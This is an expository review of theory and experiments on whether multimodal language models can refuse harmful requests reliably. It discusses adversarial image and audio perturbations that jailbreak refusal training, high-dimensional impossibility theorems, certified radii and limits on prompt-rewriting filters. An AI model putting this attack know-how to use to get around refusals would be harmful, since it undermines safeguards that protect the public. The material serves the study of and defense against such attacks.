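# Can a model that accepts images and sound be made to refuse harmful requests reliably?

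## What robust refusal means, and what changes when a model takes images or sound

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, sound or video as input. Developers train these models, like text-only ones, to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. This training handles most ordinary requests, but requests designed to get past it are harder to handle. Image input adds to the difficulty because a change too small for a person to notice can alter how a neural network interprets a picture, a weakness researchers have known about since 2013. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) shows a typical case, in which a network trained on over a million images correctly labels a photograph as a golden retriever, then labels it a cabbage butterfly after a slight change to the pixels.

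Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. From 2018 on, several groups proved that for some kinds of data, every possible classifier has adversarial examples once the input has enough dimensions, and an image has a great many. If those theorems apply to refusal, no training method can make a multimodal model refuse reliably. Whether they apply depends largely on definitions, especially that of "reliably".

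### Refusal as a decision

A request to a multimodal model is a pair, an image *x* and a text *t*. The model refuses or answers the pair as a whole, because neither the image nor the text alone determines whether the request is harmful. For example, "How do I make this?" is harmless with a photograph of a cake but harmful with a photograph of a pipe bomb.

Models produce text, though, so a person or another program has to sort that text into refusals and answers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, pass each reply to a second language model, an "oracle" that labels it harmful or harmless. The model and the oracle together form an ordinary two-way classifier, so the theory of classifiers applies, but any guarantee covers the combination and is only as good as the oracle's labels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are sceptical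 of such labels because "harmful" has no formal definition and many automatic judges count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply contains nothing dangerous. This remains a problem for theorems about refusal, which assume that each request has a true label even though borderline requests don't have one.

A model can fail by answering a harmful request (a miss) or by refusing a harmless one (a false refusal). *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* lists several test sets that measure only false refusals, using safe prompts that look risky, but either error rate can badly mislead on its own. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of small text models with some layers removed, the intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of benign ones. After the researchers removed layers and retrained the model without safety examples,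 it refused 6% of benign prompts but only 50% of unsafe ones.

As Rando and colleagues note, a defense can always produce a safe but useless model by refusing every request. That model never complies with a harmful request, whatever the attack. It is therefore a counterexample to any claim that robust refusal is impossible, unless the claim includes some condition on false refusals.

### Perturbations and threat models

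A perturbation, δ, is a change that an attacker adds to an input *x*, so that the model receives *x* + δ. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the version that proofs use, in which an input *x* of class *c* admits an ε-adversarial example if the classifier assigns a class other than *c* to some other input within distance ε of *x*. For refusal, *c* is "harmful", and answering the request counts as assigning it to the wrong class.

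*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) separates three definitions of an adversarial example. They require the classifier's decision on the changed input to differ from its original decision, from the correct decision for the changed input, or from the correct decision for the original input. The three definitions agree when the classifier was right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the correct decision. For refusal, whether a change to the image alters the correct decision depends on where the harm is. If the text spells out a harmful request, hardly any change to the pixels makes the request harmless. If the harm is in the image, a large enough change removes it, such as painting over a pipe bomb, and the model is then right to answer.

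A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, nobody can disprove claims about a defense. The usual extremes of knowledge are the white-box attacker, who can see the model's weights, and the black-box attacker, who can only send queries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the attacker's computing effort to these assumptions. Robust refusal means refusing a harmful request under every change the threat model allows.

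The usual threat model for images is narrow. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) mostly assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, cannot change the text, and can change each pixel value only slightly, by up to 8/255 of its range in the main tests. This threat model excludes attackers who reword the question or draw a new picture, so a proof of robustness under it does not cover them.

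### What a continuous input gives an attacker

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change the token "knife" slightly, only replace it with another token and test the result. Images go through a vision encoder, the part of the model that turns them into vectors the language model can process. The encoder accepts any combination of pixel values, so an attacker can raise or lower each value slightly.

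Because the output responds smoothly to these nudges, it has a gradient, which is a list of numbers giving how fast the output changes as each pixel value changes. The gradient shows which direction of small change does the most damage. Higham explains that a white-box attacker can compute it. A black-box attacker can estimate parts of it by comparing outputs for slightly different inputs.

A rough calculation shows why the number of values in an image matters. Suppose a refusal score responds equally strongly to each of the *n* values, and each value may move by ε. If the moves go up and down at random, most of them cancel, and the score shifts by around ε√*n* times its response to a single value. If every move lowers the score, nothing cancels, and the shift is ε*n* times that response. The worst case is therefore √*n* times the typical case, and for a small colour image √*n* is about 388.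 Real networks are less uniform than this, but the gap still exists. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) describes a broad class of problems in which random perturbations rarely change the decision while adversarial ones that do typically exist, so a model can pass any number of tests with random noise and still be fragile.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, called visual input a weak link because it is continuous and high-dimensional, and conjectured that sound has the same problem. The numbers for sound are similar. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second is 160,000 values, each with 65,536 possible levels in common audio formats.

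Digital images, like texts, are discrete. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, and limiting changes to 8/255 leaves at most 17 settings per value. The sets of possible images and texts are both finite, but the set of images is far larger. Qi and colleagues calculate that the number of possible images of 224 by 224 pixels, which one model of the time condensed into 32 tokens, has more than 362,000 digits. The number of 32-token texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 129 digits. Nobody can search either set exhaustively, but the colour levels are so closely spaced that the gradient remains a good guide for searching images.

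Text is vulnerable too. Rando and colleagues report that gradient methods are much less effective on text because it is discrete, but that people still find attacks by hand, through role play or persuasion, that automated methods miss. Small changes also matter in text. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) takes groups of paraphrases that share one intent and measures when a slight rewording switches a model from accepting to refusing. The difference between images and text is therefore one of degree, since an attacker can calculate how to change an image but has to search less efficiently for text that works.

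Vassilev and colleagues find that overlapping information in several kinds of input does not necessarily make a model more robust to changes in one of them, and that training on clean data alone does not seem to help. A model may therefore fail to refuse a plainly harmful text request when an attacker has doctored the image beside it, even though the text is unchanged.

### How big is a small change?

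Experiments on multimodal models mostly limit the L-infinity size of a perturbation, for example to 8/255 when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1, while many of the guarantees in later sections use L2 size. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

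A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount *a*, the L2 size of the change is about 388*a*, because the square root of 150,528 is about 388.

| Change to every value | L2 size |
|---|---|
| 0.33/255 | 0.5 |
| 0.66/255 | 1 |
| 1/255 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 |

An L2 change of 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The file could record a change of the same L2 size if it shifted 65,025 of the values (about 43% of them) by one level each, or took a single value from zero to full.

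That last case shows how the two measures differ. An L2 limit of 12.2 allows a change of 8/255 to every value, but it also lets an attacker turn 49 black pixels white, which an L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids. The L2 size of a change lies between its L-infinity size and 388 times that size. If someone proves that a decision cannot change within an L2 distance of 1, called the certified radius for that input, the proof covers changes to all values at once only up to 0.66/255 each. Covering changes of 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2.

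These distinctions matter because undefended encoders fail even under the attacks at the bottom of the table. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares defenses for CLIP, a widely used vision encoder with a matching text encoder. Without any defense, CLIP's accuracy on a set of food photographs falls from 83.9% to 0.7% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 1/255. The task is labelling pictures, which is simpler than refusing requests.

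The conversion also depends on resolution. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 values, and the same 8/255 change to each gives an L2 size of 18.3. An L2 radius is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

### Four meanings of "reliably"

The strictest standard is that a model never answers a harmful request, whatever image or wording comes with it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call a defense "complete" if it makes every output safe. Rando and colleagues observe that image classification had an obvious reason to limit what the attacker could change, since replacing a cat with a dog is no attack on a cat detector, whereas harmful output should never occur on any input.

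A weaker guarantee is refusal within a radius, which means that if the model refuses a request, it also refuses under every perturbation of the input up to a stated size. This can sometimes be proved, one input at a time. But the guarantee covers only images close to the original, and an attacker who brings their own request can usually choose the image too.

A guarantee of refusal with high probability applies to a stated distribution of requests. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) define robustness for classifiers in this way. A classifier is robust if, for an input drawn at random, the chance that some perturbation of size ε or less causes an error is below a set level. Only the input is random, and the perturbation is still the worst one available. Randomizing the perturbation as well gives robustness to noise, which is a far weaker property by the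 calculation above. But attackers don't draw their requests at random, and if 1% of harmful requests have a damaging perturbation, an attacker will look for that 1%.

Finally, refusal can be robust against a limited attacker, one who lacks the weights, has few attempts, or has little computing power. Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing on roughly these grounds. They argue that even where theory rules out perfect protection, testing can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers are able or willing to put in. A few proofs also rely on the attacker's limits. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) constructs a checker for which defeating the check beyond its intended radius belongs, in the worst case, to a harder class of computational problems than running it. Limits on attempts matter because small chances of success add up. If each attempt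 has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 63%.

A result about one of these promises may not affect the others. For example, a single successful adversarial image disproves the promise that a model will refuse harmful requests on every input, but it is little evidence against a promise about the probability of refusal.

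### Three views

Some researchers hold that failure is unavoidable, at least for broad classes of problem. Shafahi and colleagues argue this from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly all the probability lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. Higham calls regulators' robustness goals "mathematically unachievable" in a well-defined sense. Bhatt and colleagues prove a limit for filters that rewrite prompts before the model reads them.

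Pal and colleagues reply that a robust classifier can exist when the data fill only a tiny part of the input space, as they think natural images may. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had concluded from measurements on real datasets that the impossibility results are no reason to give up on more robust classifiers.

Others would accept a weaker guarantee. Because a spammer only wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, certify decisions only against that error. Seferis and colleagues state the corresponding goal for refusal, that a system which has refused a harmful query should keep refusing it under any adversarial perturbation.

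## The case for impossibility: in high dimensions most inputs lie near an error

The argument that failure is unavoidable applies even to a model that answers only one harmful request in a thousand. In two or three dimensions, those errors could cluster far from most of the requests that the model refuses. In a hundred thousand dimensions, at least for the distributions that are easiest to analyse, nearly every harmful request is close to an error, whatever shape the set of errors takes.

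### The isoperimetric inequality

Isoperimetric inequalities limit how small a boundary a set of a given size can have. The oldest example is that a sphere has the least surface of any shape with its volume. The Gaussian version, which dates from the 1970s, concerns inputs whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take any set of errors, and let *p* be the probability that a random input falls in it. Then the probability that a random input lies within L2 distance *r* of some error is at least

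Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a single normal value is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use this inequality as their main tool.

The formula is easiest to understand when the errors form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the errors are all inputs whose first coordinate is below Φ⁻¹(*p*), which have probability *p*. The inputs within *r* of them are those whose first coordinate is below Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*. Only one coordinate matters, so the formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The hard part of the proof is showing that a half-space is the best case for the defender. Any other error set with the same probability, such as a ball, a thin shell or scattered fragments, has at least as much probability within *r* of it.

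Suppose harmful inputs follow this distribution in 150,528 dimensions, one for each value in a 224 by 224 colour image, and the model misses 0.1% of them. Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, the formula gives Φ(0) when *r* = 3.09, so at least half of all harmful inputs lie within 3.09 of a miss. When *r* = 6.18 it gives Φ(3.09), so at least 99.9% lie within 6.18. A typical input has length √150,528 ≈ 388. A change of less than 1% of that length is therefore enough to reach a miss from at least half of all harmful inputs, and a change of 1.6% is enough for nearly all of them.

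This distribution is an idealization, since images drawn from it look like television static and harmful pictures do not. The example shows that high dimension can make a well-behaved model fragile, but it is not an estimate of how fragile any real model is.

The distance would also be 3.09 in ten dimensions, where a typical input has a length of about 3.2, so the change would be about as large as the input itself. In 150,528 dimensions, a typical input is more than a hundred times longer, but the distance is still 3.09.

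Making the model more accurate helps surprisingly little:

| Miss rate | Distance that reaches half of harmful inputs | Distance that reaches 99.9% | First distance as a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 5.42 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 6.18 | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.84 | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 9.09 | 1.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 10.12 | 1.8% |

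Cutting the miss rate a billionfold, from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, little more than doubles the distance from an input to the nearest miss. The miss rate would have to be below about one in 10³²⁹ for half of the inputs to be more than 10% of their length away from a miss.

Random noise is unlikely to reach these misses, even though they are close. In the half-space example, only movement along one coordinate brings an input closer to an error, and random noise is spread over all 150,528 coordinates. The noise would need a length of about 1,200, three times that of the input, to move a typical input 3.09 in the right direction.

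### Theorems that start from a mistake

In 2018 several groups used inequalities of this kind to prove theorems about classifiers. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) divides such results into two kinds. In some, adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error, and in others they follow from the geometry of the problem alone. This matters for refusal because a developer can hope to reduce test error but can do little about the geometry.

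In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) use a classifier's test error to limit how far points can be, on average, from the nearest error. Their classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. They prove that if the classifier is correct on a share *p* of the inner sphere, with *p* at least one half but less than 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. For a given share of errors, this distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies near the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the area extends almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the inner sphere's area begins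 only 0.10 above the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. When they deliberately searched the inner sphere for errors, they still found them, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on that sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the measurement for three network designs and several amounts of training data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows for that error rate. So for this problem, the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors. They also infer that adversarial errors have no distinguishing feature for a detector to find, because almost every error of an accurate model is close to some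 correctly classified input.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replace the sphere with any space that shows concentration of measure. The concentration function α(*b*) is the largest probability that can lie farther than a distance *b* from a set containing at least half of the total probability. In a concentrated space, α(*b*) falls quickly as *b* grows. The authors prove that if the error rate exceeds α(*b*₁), more than half of all inputs lie within *b*₁ of an error, and inputs farther than *b*₁ + *b*₂ from an error have a total probability of at most α(*b*₂).

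The proof has two steps. Let *S* be the set of inputs farther than *b*₁ from every error, and suppose *S* had a probability of at least one half. By the definition of α, at most α(*b*₁) of the probability would then lie farther than *b*₁ from *S*. The errors have more probability than that, so at least one error would be within *b*₁ of *S*, which contradicts the definition of *S*. So more than half of all inputs are within *b*₁ of an error. Applying the definition of α to this majority shows that all but at most α(*b*₂) of the probability lies within *b*₁ + *b*₂ of an error. In the Gaussian example, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are each about 3.09.

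This theorem applies to refusal more directly than the others do. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the "error" can be any undesired event, so it can be the model answering a harmful request. The nearby input is then itself a harmful request that the model answers, so we don't need to check whether the change removed the harm.

The theorem also covers discrete inputs. In one case, the input is a sequence of *n* independent values, and distance is the number of values that differ. With a miss rate of 0.1% and 150,528 values, at least half of all harmful inputs can be turned into misses by changing about 1,070 values, or 0.7% of them. At the same miss rate, a text of 1,000 independent tokens requires about 87 changes. Real tokens and pixels are far from independent, but the calculation shows that concentration is not limited to images.

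### Theorems that hold for perfect classifiers too

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a random Gaussian vector of dimension *d* into an image, and they assume nothing about the error rate. In the simplest version, smooth means that the generator has a Lipschitz constant *L*, so moving the vector by a distance *t* moves the image by at most *Lt*. If no class contains more than half of the images, more than 80% of images lie within 2*L* of an image that the classifier puts in a different class. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of at least √(*d* − 1), so a change of 2*L* is relatively small for a smooth generator with large *d*.

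Their general formula gives the worst results for rare classes, and harmful requests are probably rare. If a model refuses 1% of all inputs, the formula implies that about 96% of the refused inputs lie within *L* of an input that the model answers. This is because the answered inputs make up 99% of the probability, and slightly expanding a set that large covers nearly everything else.

But this theorem compares the model's decision with its own decision on nearby inputs, not with the truth, so it also applies to correct decisions. If images really came from a smooth, high-dimensional generator, even a perfect judge of harm would change its verdict within a short distance of nearly every harmful image. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that either human vision also has small adversarial examples or natural images do not come from such a generator. For refusal, the second explanation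 seems more likely, since a slight change to the pixels does not make a picture of a pipe bomb harmless.

Their 2018 experiments also showed a large gap between the theorem and practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they estimated that a quarter of images must have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's length as a vector. A network with adversarial training, meaning training on inputs perturbed to make it fail, could be fooled by changes of 0.2%, and undefended networks by changes of about 0.02%. The theorem therefore allowed a classifier fifty times more robust than the best one they tested, so it does not explain why these networks were so fragile.

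Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers agree on nearly all inputs, then under the same assumptions most images have a small perturbation that changes the decision of both. An attacker without access to one model's weights could in principle find this perturbation on the other model and use it against the first.

Shafahi and colleagues drop the generator and work with the space of possible images itself. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, an image of *n* values is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. They assume that the classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube's volume, and that the density of the class never exceeds some number *U*, where *U* = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

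1 − *U* exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify the 2π in the published theorem's exponent as a typo. If harmful images were spread evenly over the cube, then for 99.3% of them the model would answer either the image itself or another image within a distance of 1. For a 224 by 224 image, that distance is an average change of less than one grey level per value.

The condition on density is much stricter than it looks. At ε = 12.2, the L2 size of a change of 8/255 to every value, the formula gives no information once *U* exceeds about 10²⁰⁴. Because density multiplies across dimensions, a class whose images use only the middle 99% of each value's range already exceeds that limit, with a *U* of at least 10⁶⁵⁷.

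The condition on volume is easy to meet with a thousand classes but less so with two. A model either refuses or answers, so at least one of the two outcomes fills no more than half of the cube, but that outcome may not be refusal. If a model refuses some harmful text whatever picture comes with it, refusal fills the whole cube for that text and the theorem does not apply. If a model refuses every image it does not recognise, refusal fills almost the whole cube, because almost every point in the cube looks like static. The theorem then covers only the images that the model answers, so it implies at most that an attacker could cause false refusals.

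The result is weak for L-infinity changes. The formula is the same as for L2, but it guarantees almost nothing for changes far below 1, which are the L-infinity sizes of interest. Shafahi and colleagues use an example to show that this weakness is not a failure of their proof. Suppose all images in the cube are equally likely, and a classifier checks only whether one particular value is above 0.5. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can flip the decision only for the 6% of images where that value is already within 8/255 of 0.5. The same classifier is very fragile in L2, because changing that value by 0.5 is always enough to flip the decision, and 0.5 is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal of 388.

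### Small changes that add up

Experiments on multimodal models usually use an L-infinity limit. The cube theorem is weak under that limit, which is a problem for the impossibility view. The simpler mechanism described earlier, in which many small changes all push a score the same way, partly fills this gap. It doesn't involve misses or the distribution of the data.

Suppose a refusal score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights that form a random direction of length 1. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to ε can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The average absolute value of a weight is about 0.8/√*n*, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, so the largest shift is about 0.8 × ε × √*n*. For a 224 by 224 color image and a limit of 8/255, this is about 9.7.

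Whether 9.7 is a lot depends on how much the score varies between images. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.25, a randomly weighted score typically has the same standard deviation, so the attacker can move it by almost 40 standard deviations. Correlations between neighbouring pixels do not change this on average, because the weights are random.

But a trained model's weights are not random, and some choices of weights are much safer. For example, a score that gives every value the same weight measures overall brightness. If average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.1, this score has a standard deviation of 39, while the attacker can shift it by only 12.2. So the linear argument explains why a model with unstructured weights is fragile in high dimensions, but it doesn't show that every model must be. The argument is still relevant to networks because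 they begin training with random weights. Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that the Lipschitz constant of untrained networks becomes large in high dimensions.

### What happens as resolution rises

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the role of dimension directly and proved a theorem about targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class. The theorem keeps the assumptions of a cube and a bounded density, and adds that every class fills at least a fixed share *V* of the cube, however many dimensions there are. Forcing a particular class then adds at most about √(ln(1/*V*)/π) to the L2 distance. This bound does not grow with dimension, so relative to the length of the image it shrinks toward zero as dimension grows.

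The theorem also limits how much a model can gain by refusing nearly everything, which is one way around the cube result. If a model answers only 1% of the cube, a harmful image is at most about 1.2 farther from one it answers than the half-cube case suggests. If it answers only a millionth, the extra distance is at most about 2.1. For an extra distance of 12.2, the answered share would have to be around 10⁻²⁰². That share is not absurd for a model that answers only recognisable pictures, but ordinary caution would not make it nearly that small.

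The researchers shrank three sets of images, showing vegetable seeds, food and the output of ten image generators, to four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. They trained 192 networks of four designs, each with no defense or one of three defenses. With full access to each network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that fooled it, and recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each resolution, the change needed fell between the lowest resolution and the highest by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated images.

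Converted to L2 size, the same figures are less one-sided:

| Images | L2 change needed at 64 by 64 | L2 change needed at 400 by 400 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.6 times |
| Food | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 times |
| Generated pictures | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |

The attacker needs a somewhat larger total change at high resolution, but the length of the image grows 6.25 times, so the change shrinks relative to the image. This resembles the isoperimetric pattern, in which the distance stays constant while the inputs get longer.

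The resemblance does not show that the theorems explain the result. The study also finds that its image classes fill too little of the cube for the density condition to hold, and it leaves open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible. An earlier result of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that dimension alone is not responsible. They enlarge pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a *b* by *b* block of identical pixels, and prove that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of *b*, as does the length of the image. This is because a classifier can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small images, and averaging reduces the L2 size of any perturbation by at least a factor of *b*.

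Much the same could be done with the 2026 images. A network that first averaged 256 by 256 images down to 64 by 64 should keep roughly the relative robustness of the small network. It would be less accurate, since the low-resolution networks were generally less accurate on unaltered images. The measured decline is therefore good evidence about how networks behave when trained at high resolution, but not evidence of a limit on every classifier.

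### What the argument needs

The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues hold only if the miss rate is above zero. A perfect classifier exists for the two spheres, and it has no adversarial examples on either sphere. Gilmer and colleagues obtained one by training a simple network, whose only nonlinear operation is squaring, on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for a perfect classifier, and adversarial examples existed. They then started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps they could find errors.

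That experiment suggests that ordinary training can miss a robust solution even when one exists. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) supports this with a different method, which produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest number of examples. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius *r* are almost always about 1.4*r* apart, so the method can use distances between points to tell which sphere they are on. Refusal has no known structure this simple, and a miss rate of exactly zero is a very demanding standard for a model that must also answer harmless requests.

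All four theorems assume that the data is spread out in some sense, whether over a sphere, a cube, a concentrated space or the output of a smooth generator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry. It argues that the theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images may lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

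Finally, the attacker has to find the nearby error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, note that the negative results prove only that damaging perturbations exist, so a defense could still work by making them take too long to compute. Finding a neural network's nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but an attacker only needs an error that is near enough.

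Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) prove in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that an attacker can efficiently find a nearby error when inputs are made of independent values and distance is the number of values changed. The attacker only needs to draw samples from the distribution and check whether a given input is an error. The computing time is polynomial in the dimension and in one over the error rate, and the size of the change is within a constant factor of the bound in the existence theorem. Etesami and colleagues prove a similar result for Gaussian data when distance is the sum of the absolute changes, but none for the L2 distance used in the refusal example. They say their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

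They also show that an attacker's success depends heavily on the method. Trying random points near the original input almost never finds an error, even when one is guaranteed to be there. More generally, an attacker who chooses every query before seeing any answers needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension.

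## Impossibility proofs about language models and their filters

The theorems about high dimensions apply to classifiers of any kind. Other researchers have proved limits specific to language models or to the filters that developers put around them. These proofs don't assume that inputs are spread widely over a high-dimensional space, so they hold even if real images fill very little of it. How much they imply about refusal depends on their other assumptions.

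### A rewriter that leaves safe prompts alone

One way to protect a model is to rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Ideally, the rewriter turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one and leaves safe prompts unchanged. In their 2026 paper on the "defense trilemma", Bhatt and colleagues prove that no continuous rewriter can do both. A rewriter is continuous if a small enough change to the prompt makes only a small change to its output.

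In their setting, each prompt *x* has a score *f*(*x*) for how harmful the model's response is, and this score also varies continuously. A prompt is safe if it scores below a threshold τ and unsafe if it scores above it. The rewriter *D* turns each prompt into another prompt. The space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

The proof looks at fixed points, which are prompts that the rewriter leaves unchanged:

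1. If a series of fixed points gets closer and closer to some prompt *z*, then *z* is a fixed point too, because *D* is continuous. Mathematicians call such a set closed.
2. Every safe prompt is a fixed point, so any prompt that safe prompts approach is also a fixed point.
3. The safe region is open, meaning that all prompts close enough to a safe prompt are safe, because *f* is continuous.
4. In a connected space, a region that is neither empty nor the whole space cannot be both open and closed. So safe prompts must approach some prompt *z* that is not itself safe.
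5. The score of *z* cannot be above τ, because scores below τ approach it, and it cannot be below τ, because *z* is not safe. It is therefore exactly τ, and by step 2 the rewriter passes *z* on unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof by computer, so the remaining question is how well its assumptions match real defenses.

The theorem proves only that some prompt lies exactly at the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold well below the level of real harm, that prompt poses little danger. Whether the theorem applies can also depend on the threshold. In one set of scores for GPT-5-Mini, the highest was 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.50 no prompts were unsafe and the theorem did not apply. In a separate run with a threshold of 0.30, half of the 14 groups of prompts tested were unsafe.

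### From one prompt to a region

Bhatt and colleagues prove two stronger results by limiting how fast things can change. Let *L* be the Lipschitz constant of the score and *K* that of the rewriter. Then for every prompt *x* at distance *d* from *z*,

*f*(*D*(*x*)) ≥ τ − *LKd*.

The rewriter therefore cannot push prompts near *z* far below the threshold. This limits the safety margin, but it doesn't show that any of these prompts cause harm. The paper also proves that the band of prompts scoring just below τ has positive volume, but nearly all of that band consists of safe prompts, which the rewriter is supposed to leave alone. The volume may also be extremely small, because the proof guarantees only the volume of a small ball, and even a ball of radius 1 fills less than one part in 10²⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the cube of possible 224 by 224 images.

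The other result does give prompts that stay unsafe. It uses a third constant, ℓ, which is the most that the score changes per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewritten version. Because *D* leaves *z* in place, *D*(*x*) lies within *Kd* of *z*, so the rewriter moves *x* by at most (*K* + 1)*d*. That lowers the score by at most ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. Any prompt with

*f*(*x*) > τ + ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*

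therefore remains unsafe after rewriting, and if one such prompt exists, so does a whole region of them.

This condition is hard to meet. *K* is at least 1 because the rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged. The score must therefore rise more than twice as fast from *z* to the unsafe prompt as it ever changes along the rewriter's moves. If the rewriter moves even some prompts in the direction where the score changes fastest, ℓ can equal *L*, and then no prompt meets the condition.

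Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts arranged in a grid by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 grid cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then had a rewriter move prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the score fell fastest, so that it could change prompts and still satisfy the steepness condition. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. Those three did, and 65 others were also unsafe after rewriting. But nobody trying to make prompts safe would choose this rewriter. Rewriters that could jump across the grid left fewer cells unsafe, 55 with jumps of one cell and none with jumps of up to eight.

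### Why a refusal escapes the theorem

Refusal is also discontinuous. Suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own harm score, and that the threshold is 0.5. A rewriter that leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged and changes the rest to 0 makes every output safe and preserves the meaning of every safe prompt. The theorem does not cover this rewriter because it is discontinuous at 0.5. A filter that replaces each flagged prompt with a request for a standard refusal works in the same way. But the example assumes that the filter knows the exact harm score, while a real filter estimates it and can be wrong. Discontinuity therefore avoids the trilemma without solving the problem of recognising harm.

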